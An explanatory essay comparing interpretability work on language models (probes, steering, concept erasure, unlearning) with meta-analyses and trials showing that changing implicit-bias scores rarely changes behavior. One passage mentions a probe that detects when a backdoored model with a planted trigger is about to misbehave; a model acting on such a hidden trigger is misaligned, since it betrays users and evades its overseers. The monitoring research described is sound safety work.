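# When changing what a model represents fails to change what it does

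## Internal measures, decisions and the inference between them

Measurements of a language model's internal states sometimes conflict with its answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases, 144 of them dangerous, to the model Qwen 2.5 7B. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states separated the dangerous cases from the harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model's written replies flagged only 65 of the 144 dangerous cases (45%). A more careful reading of the same replies raised that figure to 73%.

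The classifier's output is an *internal measure*, a number computed from a model's inner states or weights. The reply is a *decision*, meaning the answer, choice or action the model gives in the task that matters. Much work on AI safety changes internal measures in the hope of changing decisions. Psychologists had a similar hope about people and ran hundreds of experiments to shift scores on tests of automatic associations. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) found that behavior hardly changed.

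### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each list. Each list is a vector, written h, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector as a channel that all the layers share. Each layer takes it as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Changing h at the fourteenth layer therefore changes the input to every later layer.

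A *probe* is a simple classifier that turns h into a guess about some property of the input. In its most common form it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as h. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers collect examples with known labels, say dangerous and harmless, and adjust w and b until p comes close to the labels. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's reading depends only on how far h lies along it.

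If the probe also does well on examples outside its training set, the property is *decodable*, which is a fact about the activations. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and no part of the model receives p. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) called this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method and noted that early work had largely assumed that models use what probes find. A property is *causally used* only if changing it inside the model changes the output.

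Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen dangerous case a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The triage probe reached 0.982.

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the probe's AUROC of 98.2% and the 45.1% measured from the model's replies. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because an AUROC involves no cut-off, whereas a reply either raises the alarm or doesn't. A probe can also score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the property of interest. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only where a case came from would therefore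 reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

### Steering, erasure and unlearning

*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αŵ

Here ŵ is a direction scaled to length one, and α sets the size and sign of the push along it. The direction may be the weight vector of a probe, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses the second method, adding the vector at layer 40 at every token and comparing the results with a run at α = 0. That run shows what the model does without a push, but not what an arbitrary push of the same size would do. To test that, researchers need a *matched random control*, which uses a random direction at the same layer and strength.

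*Erasure* takes a direction away. The simplest version is a projection,

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

which subtracts from h whatever part of it lies along ŵ, much as a shadow on the floor keeps an object's position and loses its height. If ŵ is the probe's own direction, w·h′ is zero for every input, and the probe gives the same reading, σ(b), to all of them.

A newly trained probe might still find the property along some other direction, so the current standard is stricter. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) defines *linear guardedness* as the condition that no linear predictor using the edited activations can beat the best constant guess. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a widely used method, achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the activations. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method, showed that the best projection is generally oblique. Guardedness determines which directions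 must be removed but not where the points land, so their new positions can be chosen to preserve more of everything else. A more flexible classifier may still recover the property, because the guarantee covers only linear predictors.

*Unlearning* aims to remove particular knowledge or data from a trained model, such as instructions for making a pathogen or one person's private records, usually by changing the model's weights. Researchers judge the result with output metrics and internal metrics. Output metrics measure the model's accuracy on questions about the unwanted material, the probability it gives to the old answers, and its performance on unrelated tasks, which should not get worse. Internal metrics measure how far weights or activations have moved, whether a probe can still recover the knowledge, and how closely the model resembles one trained from the start without the data. Either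 kind of metric can change without the other. For example, a model may stop giving an answer that a probe can still recover from its activations.

### Implicit measures and effect sizes

In psychology, researchers use an *implicit measure* to infer people's attitudes from their speed or errors on a task, without asking them directly. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) recommend using "implicit" to mean "indirectly measured" rather than "unconscious", as it is often understood, because nobody has shown that the scores reflect only an unconscious process.

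Their subject, the Implicit Association Test or IAT, is the best-known example. Words or pictures appear one at a time, and the participant sorts each into its category by pressing a left or a right key. Four categories share the two keys. In one part of the test, flowers and pleasant words might go to the left key while insects and unpleasant words go to the right. In another part, flowers and insects switch keys, so insects share a key with pleasant words. Suppose a participant takes 780 milliseconds on average when flowers are paired with pleasant words and 930 when insects are. (These times are invented, though *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) reports an average of about 790 for correct answers in an online version about two presidential candidates.) The 150-millisecond difference suggests that this person associates pleasantness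 more easily with flowers than with insects. The standard score, D, is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the person's response times across both parts. With a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds, D is 0.5.

When people take the test twice, their two scores correlate at only about 0.50 on average. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues consider that adequate for comparing groups but not for diagnosing an individual.

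Comparing groups is what an experiment does, and an *effect size* expresses its result in units that do not depend on the test. The usual one is

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

Suppose an untreated group averages 0.50 on the IAT, a group that went through some exercise averages 0.38, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.40. The size of d is then 0.12/0.40, or 0.30. Hedges' g is the same quantity with a small correction for small samples. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen treated person will score lower than a randomly chosen untreated person only about 58% of the time. The AUROC is based on the same pairwise comparison, so it can be roughly converted to d. Under the same assumption, the triage probe's AUROC of 0.982 would correspond to a d of about 3.

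### The two links

The practical reasoning behind attempts to change implicit measures came from theories that divide mental processes into automatic and deliberate ones. As Forscher and colleagues set it out, these theories suggested that changing the automatic processes would change the behavior that depends on them. Work on AI models often follows the same path. The inference has two links:

1. The intervention moves the measure.
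2. The thing the measure is supposed to track, its target, drives the decision.

Both must be in place before we can conclude that the intervention will change the decision, and the change in the measure must also reflect a change in the target. For example, someone who follows an instruction to fake an Implicit Association Test (IAT) will get a different score even though their associations are the same.

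Changing an internal measure can leave the decision unchanged, as a toy model shows. Suppose the model's activations are two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂), that both tend to rise when a message describes a danger, and the model raises the alarm whenever h₂ is above zero. A researcher trains a probe, which learns w = (1, 0) and b = 0 because h₁ follows danger a little more cleanly. For a dangerous message with h = (2, −1), the probe gives σ(2), about 0.88, but the model raises no alarm. The researcher then steers along the probe's direction with α = 3. The activations become (5, −1) and the probe's reading rises above 0.99, but the model still raises no alarm because h₂ is still −1.

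Nothing about this depends on the numbers. For any linear probe,

w·(h + αŵ) + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖

where ŵ is w scaled to length one and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive push along a probe's own direction must raise that probe's reading at that layer, whatever the rest of the model does with the change. Erasure along the same direction must flatten the reading, for the same reason. In these cases the movement of the measure is arithmetic, and reporting it as a finding adds nothing. After retraining or unlearning, by contrast, a shift in a probe's reading is a real empirical result, and yet it leaves the second link exactly as open as it was.

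In the miniature, a push along h₂ would do the reverse, setting off the alarm while leaving the probe at 0.88. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both patterns in real networks, using image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from parts of the final layer that no longer affected the answer, but could barely read it from parts of the middle layers that did affect it.

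Evidence that a representation influences a decision has to come from the decision itself. If steering along a direction consistently changes a behavior, Barez and colleagues count that as evidence of such influence, though one steering vector may disturb several features at once. A null result is harder to interpret, because when erasing a property leaves the output unchanged, the model may never have used that property or may have a second copy of it elsewhere.

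A measure can predict a model's decisions well and still be useless for changing them. In the miniature model, the probe would predict alarms quite well across ordinary messages because h₁ and h₂ rise together, but the prediction fails once someone moves h₁ alone. Predicting behavior and changing it therefore require different evidence. A monitor only has to rank cases correctly on the kind of input it will meet. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe that detects when a model with a planted trigger is about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99, and they point out that this job requires no claim about causes. Basu and colleagues likewise suggest that their triage probe could flag risky cases for human review. For someone who wants to change behavior, a good probe can at most suggest where to intervene. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes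 only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to test.

### Where the comparison with people is loose

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares the study of models' internals to the turn psychology took around the 1960s, when researchers began to study mental representations as well as stimulus and response. Both fields face the logical problem of the two links, but the quality of their evidence differs.

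Psychologists infer an association from the key presses behind an IAT score, then ask whether it bears on another kind of behavior. They never observe the association itself. The test–retest correlation is 0.50, so noise in the scores can hide a real connection between a changed association and changed behavior. Noise is a much weaker explanation in research on models, because activations can be copied out directly and the same input under the same settings gives essentially the same numbers each time. Researchers still have to interpret those numbers. "Danger" is a name that people attach to a direction in the 3,584 numbers after choosing the examples and the labels.

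The larger difference is in what experimenters can do. A psychologist can give people an experience, such as an exercise that pairs certain faces with pleasant words, and hope that the association shifts, but cannot see how the same person would have acted at the same moment without it. A researcher with access to a model can run the same message with and without αŵ and see the effect on that single decision. However, adding a large αŵ can move h to a value that no ordinary input would produce, so a changed answer may be a sign of damage.

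Disappointing results in people therefore don't predict the results in models, where the tools are more direct and the second link, from the internal measure to behavior, is easier to test. The human results are still worth knowing in detail because psychologists spent years changing the measure before anyone pooled the experiments and checked whether behavior had changed too.

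## Randomized experiments on people

Forscher and colleagues collected experiments on changing people's scores on implicit measures, to find out which procedures change the scores and whether behavior changes with them. From about 4,900 records they kept 342 articles, containing 492 studies, 571 separate samples and 87,418 participants. Only 94 of the 571 samples had also completed a behavioral task.

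To qualify, a study had to compare separate groups in an experiment, give an implicit test after the procedure had begun, and concern an association that participants already held. For example, most non-Black people find it easier to pair White faces with good words and Black faces with bad ones than the reverse. Experiments that taught people new attitudes, such as attitudes towards fictitious groups, did not qualify.

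### Twelve kinds of procedure

Forscher and colleagues sorted the experimental conditions into twelve categories by what participants did, regardless of what the original researchers expected to happen. Direct procedures use the concepts in the test. For example, to weaken the association between White people and goodness, experimenters showed participants pictures of admired Black people and despised White people. Indirect procedures work through another concept. Participants might take the perspective of a Black person, which in theory links Black people to the participant's self, something most people feel good about. In other experiments, participants received a goal, such as appearing less shy on a test of shyness.

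Each of these three approaches can strengthen or weaken an association, which makes six categories. The other six are threats to a person's identity (such as being reminded of death or expecting to give a speech to judges), affirmations of that identity, positive moods, negative moods, mental depletion (such as holding a long number in mind during the test) and neutral control conditions.

No study compared all twelve. Three-quarters of the studies set a neutral condition against something else, and most of the others compared a procedure with its opposite. Network meta-analysis, a method from medical statistics, can join up such a patchwork, because two comparisons that share a condition imply a third:

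g(B vs neutral) = g(A vs neutral) − g(A vs B)

Suppose that procedure A lowers scores by 0.30 relative to a neutral condition and by 0.20 relative to procedure B. Then B should lower them by about 0.10 relative to neutral, even if nobody has ever run that experiment. The full model combines direct and indirect comparisons of this kind for all the categories at once:

yᵢ ~ N(α, Σ + Sᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the list of effects in study i, and α is the list of average effects the model estimates, one for each procedure compared with neutral. The observed effects vary around those averages because of sampling error within the study (Sᵢ) and real differences between studies (Σ).

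The method assumes that a procedure works much the same way whatever experimenters compare it with. Forscher and colleagues checked this and found no clear sign that studies with different designs gave different estimates for the same procedure (p = .107, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 11% of the time).

### Scores and behavior side by side

The table shows each procedure's average effect relative to a neutral condition, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data). Positive numbers mean more of people's initial bias, and negative numbers mean less.

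| Procedure | Effect on implicit measures (g) | Effect on behavior (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken association directly | −0.23 (−0.30 to −0.16) | −0.10 (−0.20 to −0.01) |
| Weaken association indirectly | −0.23 (−0.30 to −0.16) | no significant effect |
| Goal to weaken bias | −0.29 (−0.37 to −0.21) | no significant effect |
| Strengthen association directly | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.28) | no significant effect |
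| Strengthen association indirectly | 0.14 (0.04 to 0.24) | no significant effect |
| Goal to strengthen bias | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.28) | no significant effect |
| Mental depletion | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.40) | no studies |
| Threat | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) | 0.39 (0.14 to 0.64) |
| Affirmation | −0.02 (−0.20 to 0.17) | no studies |
| Positive mood | −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.11) | no studies |
| Negative mood | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | no studies |

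Seven procedures moved implicit scores, but none by as much as 0.30 on average. The true effect also varied between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.31, larger than any average in the implicit column. If the true effects follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of the direct attempts to weaken an association did nothing or made it stronger.

Directly weakening an association was the only approach that clearly reduced both implicit scores and biased behavior. The effect was 0.23 on scores and 0.10 on behavior, and the interval for behavior reaches almost to zero. In a random pair of one treated and one untreated person, the treated person would have the lower score about 56% of the time and show less biased behavior about 53% of the time. Giving people a goal to be less biased changed implicit scores the most but had no significant effect on behavior.

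The six threat procedures in the behavioral analysis showed the opposite pattern. They barely changed implicit scores (g = 0.05) but raised biased behavior by 0.39, the largest average effect in either column. The sample is small and the interval is wide, but a researcher who screened procedures by their effect on implicit scores would have judged threat harmless.

Several theories predict that automatic associations matter most when people act on impulse. To test this, Forscher and colleagues coded each behavior as impulsive, deliberate or unclear. The impulsive behaviors included how close people with a fear of spiders would go to a house spider, and the deliberate ones included performance on a mathematics test. Impulsive behaviors changed more (p = .005), but the distinction did not explain why behavior had changed less than implicit scores (p = .316). Both results are tentative because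 the coders often had too little information to classify a behavior with confidence.

### Testing for mediation

Average effects can't show whether the people whose scores changed were also the ones whose behavior changed. For that, Forscher and colleagues tested *mediation*, in which an intervention changes an outcome by way of some variable in between, here the implicit score. The test multiplies two quantities:

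indirect effect = a × b

The first, a, is the correlation between receiving the procedure and the implicit score. The second, b, measures how closely the score is associated with behavior after controlling for the procedure. If either is zero, the procedure does not change behavior through the score.

Across the 63 two-condition samples with complete data, the combined indirect effect was indistinguishable from zero (p = .637), as was the effect in each category. The estimates varied so little between studies that the model would run only with that variation fixed at zero, so the average is unlikely to mask a group of studies with strong mediation. Forscher and colleagues ran the same test on explicit measures, which ask people about their attitudes directly. In 187 samples, changes in implicit scores did not explain changes in explicit scores either (p = .735).

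The weak correlation between implicit scores and behavior, only .09 across the experiments, helps explain the result. Even if this correlation were entirely causal, a procedure that shifted the score by 0.23 standard deviations would shift behavior by only about 0.02 standard deviations (0.23 × 0.09). Noise in implicit tests hides part of any real connection, and with a test–retest correlation of 0.50, correcting for it would roughly double the figure, to 0.04. Earlier reviews of correlational studies found correlations between .10 and .28, but even the highest of these gives a shift of only about 0.06 before correction. Effects this small would be of little use to anyone trying to change behavior, even if the mediation test had confirmed them.

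A mediation test is also weaker evidence than the experiment it comes from. Experimenters can randomly assign the procedure but not the changes in score, so a third factor may distort b, the estimated effect of the score on behavior. Most such factors would exaggerate mediation, although some could hide it. Forscher and colleagues therefore leave several explanations open, including poor measurement and the possibility that the associations have no effect on behavior at all.

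### How far the results reach

Researchers are more likely to publish effects that cross the conventional threshold of p = .05, which can inflate the average effect. Forscher and colleagues found signs of this in the implicit results. Effects that missed the threshold appeared only 0.37 times as often as expected from sampling error alone. Imprecise studies, which tend to be small, also reported larger effects than precise ones, as would be expected if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. However, published and unpublished studies did not differ clearly (p = .083).

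The same checks found no significant bias in the behavioral results, but with far fewer studies they could easily have missed it. If only the implicit effects are inflated, scores moved less than reported, which makes the true gap between scores and behavior narrower than the table suggests without making the effects on behavior any larger.

The behavioral evidence also has weaknesses. Some studies recorded what people did, such as how far they sat from a Black person or how much chocolate they said they had eaten. Others asked what people intended to do or would do in an imagined situation, such as how willing they would be to join a game of beer pong. Many measured a single act without a standard procedure. A noisy behavioral task can make a real effect look smaller than it is, but noise in the implicit test cannot explain why behavior hardly changed.

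82% of the samples consisted entirely of university students, and most participants were White and attended a single laboratory session. Only 17 samples (3%) had a procedure lasting more than one session, and only 38 (under 7%) took an implicit test after a longer delay. The meta-analysis therefore provides strong evidence about brief exercises but only weak evidence about long programs.

The meta-analysis left out newly formed attitudes, for which results look different. Forscher and colleagues describe two experiments by Smith, Ratliff and Nosek, who told participants that unfamiliar policy proposals came from either Democrats or Republicans, choosing the party at random. Implicit attitudes fully accounted for the party label's effect on people's stated opinions, both immediately and five days later. The experiments measured opinions rather than actions, but they show that the mediation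 test can give a positive result.

### How long a changed score lasts

A changed score can influence later decisions only if the change lasts, and Calvin Lai and many collaborators examined whether it does in two large projects using the IAT. The first, *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (Lai, Marini and colleagues, 2014), was a contest in which teams of researchers submitted 17 interventions to reduce the preference for White over Black people that the test measures. Teams could revise their interventions between rounds. Four studies with 17,021 participants tested each intervention between three and four times on average.

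Eight of the 17 interventions lowered scores immediately. The successful ones showed people admirable Black figures and villainous White ones, repeatedly paired Black faces with positive words, or taught a strategy for overriding the bias. Asking people to consider egalitarian values or take another person's perspective did not lower scores. No intervention consistently changed the racial preferences people reported.

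The failure of perspective-taking seems inconsistent with the effect of −0.23 that Forscher and colleagues found for indirect procedures. The choice of participants may explain part of the difference. In the meta-analysis, weakening associations indirectly had an effect of −0.28 among students but only −0.08 among other people, and the contest recruited volunteers online.

*Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) retested the eight winning interventions, this time with a follow-up, along with a sham intervention from the contest that taught people to fake the test. The two studies had 6,321 participants in total. In the larger one, students at 17 American universities took the race IAT before the intervention, immediately after it, and again an average of about two days later.

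The most effective real intervention was a story told in the second person, in which a White man assaults the reader and throws them into the trunk of his car, and a young Black man comes to the rescue. In another, participants made an if-then plan to think "good" whenever they saw a Black face. The sham told participants to slow down when Black faces shared a key with bad words and to speed up when White faces did. The average D scores in the larger study show how each group changed:

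| Group | Before | Straight after | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Rescue story | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| If-then plan | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Pairing faces with words | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Faking instructions | 0.55 | −0.16 | 0.46 |

Scores fell even in the group that received no intervention, probably because people get better at the test with practice. Without that group, every intervention would have seemed to have a lasting effect, because all the follow-up scores were lower than the starting scores.

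With both studies pooled, all nine interventions immediately reduced scores relative to the control group, by between 0.15 and 1.03 standard deviations. At follow-up, the effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.12. Only the if-then plan came close to having a lasting effect, and Lai and colleagues think its result in the larger study was probably a false positive because they made so many comparisons. A small sample cannot explain the lack of lasting effects. The larger study had a 99% chance of detecting a lasting effect of 0.32, the average immediate effect of the interventions that had worked in the contest.

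Lai and colleagues conclude that the effects also faded quickly, within a day or so. Some participants returned within a day and others after several days, but the length of the delay made no detectable difference. In the smaller study, a mistake with the invitations even led 91 people to take the second session less than an hour after the first.

Faking, the sham intervention, moved scores about twice as far as the best real intervention, though it doesn't change a person's associations. Some of the real interventions also told people how to approach the test. One had people read about the benefits of multiculturalism, then told them to think "Black = Good" during the test. So part of the immediate change in scores may reflect what people did during the test rather than a change in their associations.

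Neither study recorded behavior. The smaller one asked two yes-or-no questions about affirmative action at follow-up, and the answers did not differ between the groups (p = .39). Two questions are a crude measure, and by then the scores had returned to the control group's level.

Lasting change may still be possible with other methods. Using an earlier version of the meta-analysis, Lai and colleagues found that 22 of 585 experiments had examined change beyond a single session. Nine showed lasting change, seven showed none and six had mixed results. The experiments differed too much in method to show what made the change last.

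### A trial with New York police officers

Police departments adopted implicit bias training long before anyone knew whether it affected policing. In a CBS News survey of 109 American departments, 105 reported providing it. New York's department began a one-day course, Fair and Impartial Policing, in 2018 and let researchers evaluate it in a randomized experiment. *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2020) describes the training and its effects on officers' knowledge, and *Implicit bias training for police* (Worden, Najdowski and colleagues, 2024) reports the enforcement results for 14,471 officers.

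The department wanted to train everyone, which ruled out a permanent control group, so the researchers used a *stepped-wedge* design. They divided the police commands, such as precincts and transit districts, into ten clusters, which took the course one after another in random order. The researchers could then compare trained clusters with those still waiting in the same weeks, which kept them from mistaking a citywide rise or fall in arrests for an effect of training. In the end, 93% of officers trained with their assigned cluster.

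To measure knowledge, the researchers surveyed officers on the day of the course, before it on some days and after it on others. Officers surveyed beforehand answered 45% of twelve factual items correctly, while those surveyed afterwards answered 61% correctly. Before the course, 25% agreed with one of its central lessons, that implicit biases are easier to manage than to change, and afterwards still only half did. Attitudes shifted less. For example, the share of officers concerned about police bias towards the public rose from 33% to 44%.

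Some of the knowledge had faded by a follow-up survey 2 to 13 months after the course. After adjustment for who responded, agreement with that central lesson had dropped back to between 32% and 35%. In the survey, 42% of officers said they had not tried to apply the training in the previous month, 31% said they had sometimes tried to use its strategies, and 27% said they had done so frequently. These percentages are rough because only about one officer in ten responded.

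To measure behavior, the researchers used the department's records of stops, frisks, searches, arrests, summonses and uses of force. For each kind of action, they estimated whether training changed the likelihood that the person involved was Black rather than White, or Hispanic rather than White. None of the estimated effects was statistically significant. They also looked for larger effects among officers of different ethnic groups and among those most motivated to act without prejudice, and again found no significant effects. In the accepted manuscript, Worden and colleagues concluded that they had detected no evidence of an effect on behavior. They changed this to "isolated and weak evidence" in the published abstract but left the sentence giving the results unchanged.

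The training changed officers' awareness of bias, but the trial did not measure their implicit scores. It therefore tests whether knowing about bias changes how officers act, and cannot show whether a change in their associations would have changed their enforcement. The course mainly taught officers to manage their biases, although one of its five strategies, seeking positive contact with people unlike themselves, was meant to reduce them. Worden and colleagues also note in their 2020 report that no scientific evidence directly ties officers' implicit bias to disparities in enforcement. If the disparities have other causes, even a perfect course on implicit bias would leave them in place. The trial could also have missed a small effect among the many other influences on daily police work.

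Calvin Lai and Jacklyn Lisnek surveyed 3,764 officers from other departments before, immediately after and one month after a day of training by the Anti-Defamation League, a nonprofit. Washington University in St. Louis' *Commonly used police diversity training unlikely to change officers' behavior, study finds* reports that the officers still understood bias better a month later, but their increased concern about bias and motivation to use the training's strategies had faded. The researchers relied on officers' self-reports and did not observe them at work.

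A small controlled study in Sacramento had a more encouraging result. According to Washington State University's *Test of police implicit bias training shows modest improvement in WSU-led study*, 50 officers received 12 hours of training that combined coursework with simulated encounters, and then reviewed their own responses. Researchers coded body-camera footage from real patrols, noting for example whether an officer gave a polite greeting or explained the reason for the encounter. The trained officers improved slightly compared with a control group, especially in how they treated homeless people, and discrimination complaints against them fell from 21 to 11. Counts this low can change a good deal by chance. The footage is stronger evidence because it records the behavior itself. But the university's account gives no implicit bias scores, so practice with feedback may have improved the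 officers' conduct directly, without changing their associations.

### Recent trials that measured decisions

Researchers still measure bias more often than its consequences. *Tackling healthcare providers bias* (2025) reviewed interventions for healthcare providers and found that 32% of the studies measured implicit bias and only 6% measured patient outcomes.

*Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (Merla, Gabbert and Scott, 2025) covers 38 studies, all with a decision as the outcome, such as a verdict, a grade or a choice of whom to hire. Four had tried to alter automatic associations, and only one of these reduced bias in the decisions. Its participants completed sentences about how much Arab people differ from one another, and afterwards showed no bias in a simulated hiring task. The change in their perception of the group's variety accounted for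 the reduction, so a mediation test did succeed here, though for that perception and not for an implicit score.

Another of the four measured both an implicit score and a decision. Participants briefly embodied a Black avatar in virtual reality and then acted as jurors. Their race IAT scores fell, and they became more confident in not-guilty verdicts. But the control group's verdicts showed no racial disparity, so the intervention had no bias to remove, and the study cannot show that a lower score leads to a fairer decision.

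Changing how people made decisions reduced bias more often than trying to change the people themselves. Of 18 studies that altered the procedure or the information available, 14 clearly reduced bias, compared with 7 of 18 that tried to change the decision-maker. Teachers who graded with a detailed rubric no longer showed the racial disparity that appeared under looser standards. A fixed protocol for managing labor reduced caesarean rates among Black patients and improved the health of their newborns.

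Most of the 38 studies used simplified tasks, and only six measured anything after a delay, so these success rates may not hold in courts or hospitals. Implicit scores also mattered to the outcome. In some hiring experiments, researchers grouped candidates on the page by sex or ethnicity, which led people to choose more women and minority candidates. This grouping had less effect on people with higher scores on a gender IAT, even though nobody had tried to change those scores.

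## Why a measure can move while the decision does not

Forscher and colleagues offer four explanations for their results. The experiments may have measured the wrong behavior. Some other process may have cancelled the effect. The scores may have changed for reasons unrelated to people's associations. Or the associations may have no influence on what people do. The meta-analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, but a neural network small enough to compute by hand shows how they differ.

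### A network with a spare copy

Another toy model, like the earlier one, has two numbers for each patient's message, but here one is nearly a copy of the other. The first, u, is positive for dangerous messages and negative for harmless ones. Across messages, it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second, v, equals u plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A later layer computes an alarm score, y = 2u, and the model raises the alarm when y is above zero.

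A probe given only v sorts about 94% of messages correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.99. As before, steering along the probe's direction doesn't change the alarm, because y doesn't depend on v.

For small pushes in any network, a first-order rule gives the effect of steering:

Δy ≈ α ∇f·ŵ

The function f turns activations into the output, and its gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each activation changes. In this network the gradient is (2, 0). Steering along v means ŵ = (0, 1), so the product ∇f · ŵ is zero. Steering along u with α = 3 raises y by 6. A probe's direction might also be mixed, such as (0.6, 0.8). A push of 3 along that direction raises y by 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, although the probe gives more weight to v, which does not affect the alarm.

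In the rule, the effect of a push of a given size depends on the angle θ between the probe's direction and the gradient, not on the probe's accuracy, because ∇f·ŵ = ‖∇f‖ cos θ. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√3584, or 0.017, so a random push typically has less than 2% of the effect of the best push of the same size. A push along a probe direction with a cosine of 0.1 would have about six times the effect of a typical random push, but only a tenth of the effect of the best one.

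The rule is exact only when the output is a linear function of the activations. If the model instead raises the alarm with probability σ(2u), that probability is 0.12 for a message at u = −1. For a push of 0.1 along u, the rule gives a rise of 0.021, and the true rise is 0.023. For a push of 3, the rule gives 0.63, and the true rise is 0.86. Far from the threshold, at u = −4, the curve is so flat that a push of half a unit changes the probability by less than 0.001.

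A yes-or-no decision can also hide a real effect. In the original network, a push of 0.5 along u moves a message at u = −1 from y = −2 to y = −1, halfway to the threshold, but an experimenter who only counts alarms will record no change. Recording y as well would distinguish a number that the model uses from one it doesn't use.

### When one direction carries two properties

Steering can also change more than the researcher wanted. Suppose the model has a second output, the reading level of its reply, with a gradient of (1, 1). A push of 1 along u raises the alarm score by 2 and the reading level by 1, so worried parents get a warning in harder language. A researcher who steers only along u would not find the cleaner intervention, which is to raise u by 1 and lower v by 1. This still raises the alarm score by 2 but leaves the reading level unchanged.

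Sometimes no intervention can change the alarm score without also changing the reading level. If the reading level depends on u alone, with a gradient of (3, 0), then any choice of ŵ that raises the alarm score by 1 also raises the reading level by 1.5, because the two properties share a direction at that layer.

Another drawback of a constant push is that it moves every message by the same amount. If the model wrongly places a dangerous message at u = −1, a push of 1.5 will set off the alarm, but so will the same push on every harmless message at −1.

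### The wrong behavior

Now suppose v controls how urgent the reply sounds, with an urgency score of z = 3v. Steering v up by 1 raises the urgency score by 3 but doesn't affect the alarm. Someone who counted only alarms would wrongly conclude that v has no effect on the model's output.

Forscher and colleagues may have had this problem. They included any behavioral task that seemed to concern the same association as the implicit test, whether or not anyone expected the procedure to affect it. For a test that pairs race with good and bad, one such task was choosing between donating to children in South African slums and donating to children in Colombian slums.

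In *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism*, Gawronski (2019) argues that scores on implicit measures should predict behavior well only when the measure and the behavior match in content and in the conditions under which people respond. On content, he cites a meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues in which the IAT and behavior correlated at .37 on average when their content corresponded closely and at .02 when the correspondence was low.

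A test that people answer quickly should predict spontaneous acts better than deliberate ones. Experiments that measured both kinds of act tend to support this, but comparisons between studies do not. Gawronski suspects that noise explains the mismatch, since researchers often measure spontaneous behavior with a single item, which would weaken its correlation with any other measure.

The experiments provide little support for this explanation. Forscher and colleagues tested whether the match between the implicit task and the behavior accounted for the gap in effects. The result, again tentative, fell just short of significance (p = .060).

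### An opposing pathway

In another version of the network, the alarm score is y = 2u + v − r, where r is a number that a later layer copies from v. Increasing v by 3 adds 3 to the score directly and subtracts 3 through r, so the score doesn't change. The gradient for v, counting both routes, is zero, as it would be if the model didn't use v.

A researcher can tell these cases apart by repeating the push while holding r at its value from the ordinary run. If v feeds the alarm, y now rises by 3.

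Psychologists have no such procedure. Forscher and colleagues suggest that many of the exercises may also have changed a second process that works against the associations, but they can't say what it would be. Gawronski describes a similar cancellation inside the IAT. If an exercise strengthened both a bias and people's control over it, the score might stay the same.

### A score that moves without its target

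Gawronski writes a score on any psychological test as a sum:

X = C + E_S + E_R

A test score combines what the test is meant to measure (C), systematic error (E_S) and random error (E_R). On a race Implicit Association Test (IAT), a person with negative associations with Black people has to suppress an urge to press the "negative" key whenever a Black face belongs on the other key. The score therefore depends partly on how well people suppress urges, which psychologists call executive control. An exercise that changes executive control will change the score even if it doesn't change the associations.

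Gawronski and several colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2010 with faces that differed in both race and age. Half the participants counted Black and White faces, and the other half counted young and old ones. On an evaluative priming task, which measures attitudes by how a face affects people's next response, racial bias appeared only among people attending to race, and age bias only among those attending to age. On a second test, which relies on people mistaking their reaction to a face for a reaction to something else, both biases appeared whatever people were counting. Attention had probably changed how the priming task worked and not the biases, although a researcher who used only that task could have concluded that people have these biases only when they attend to race or age.

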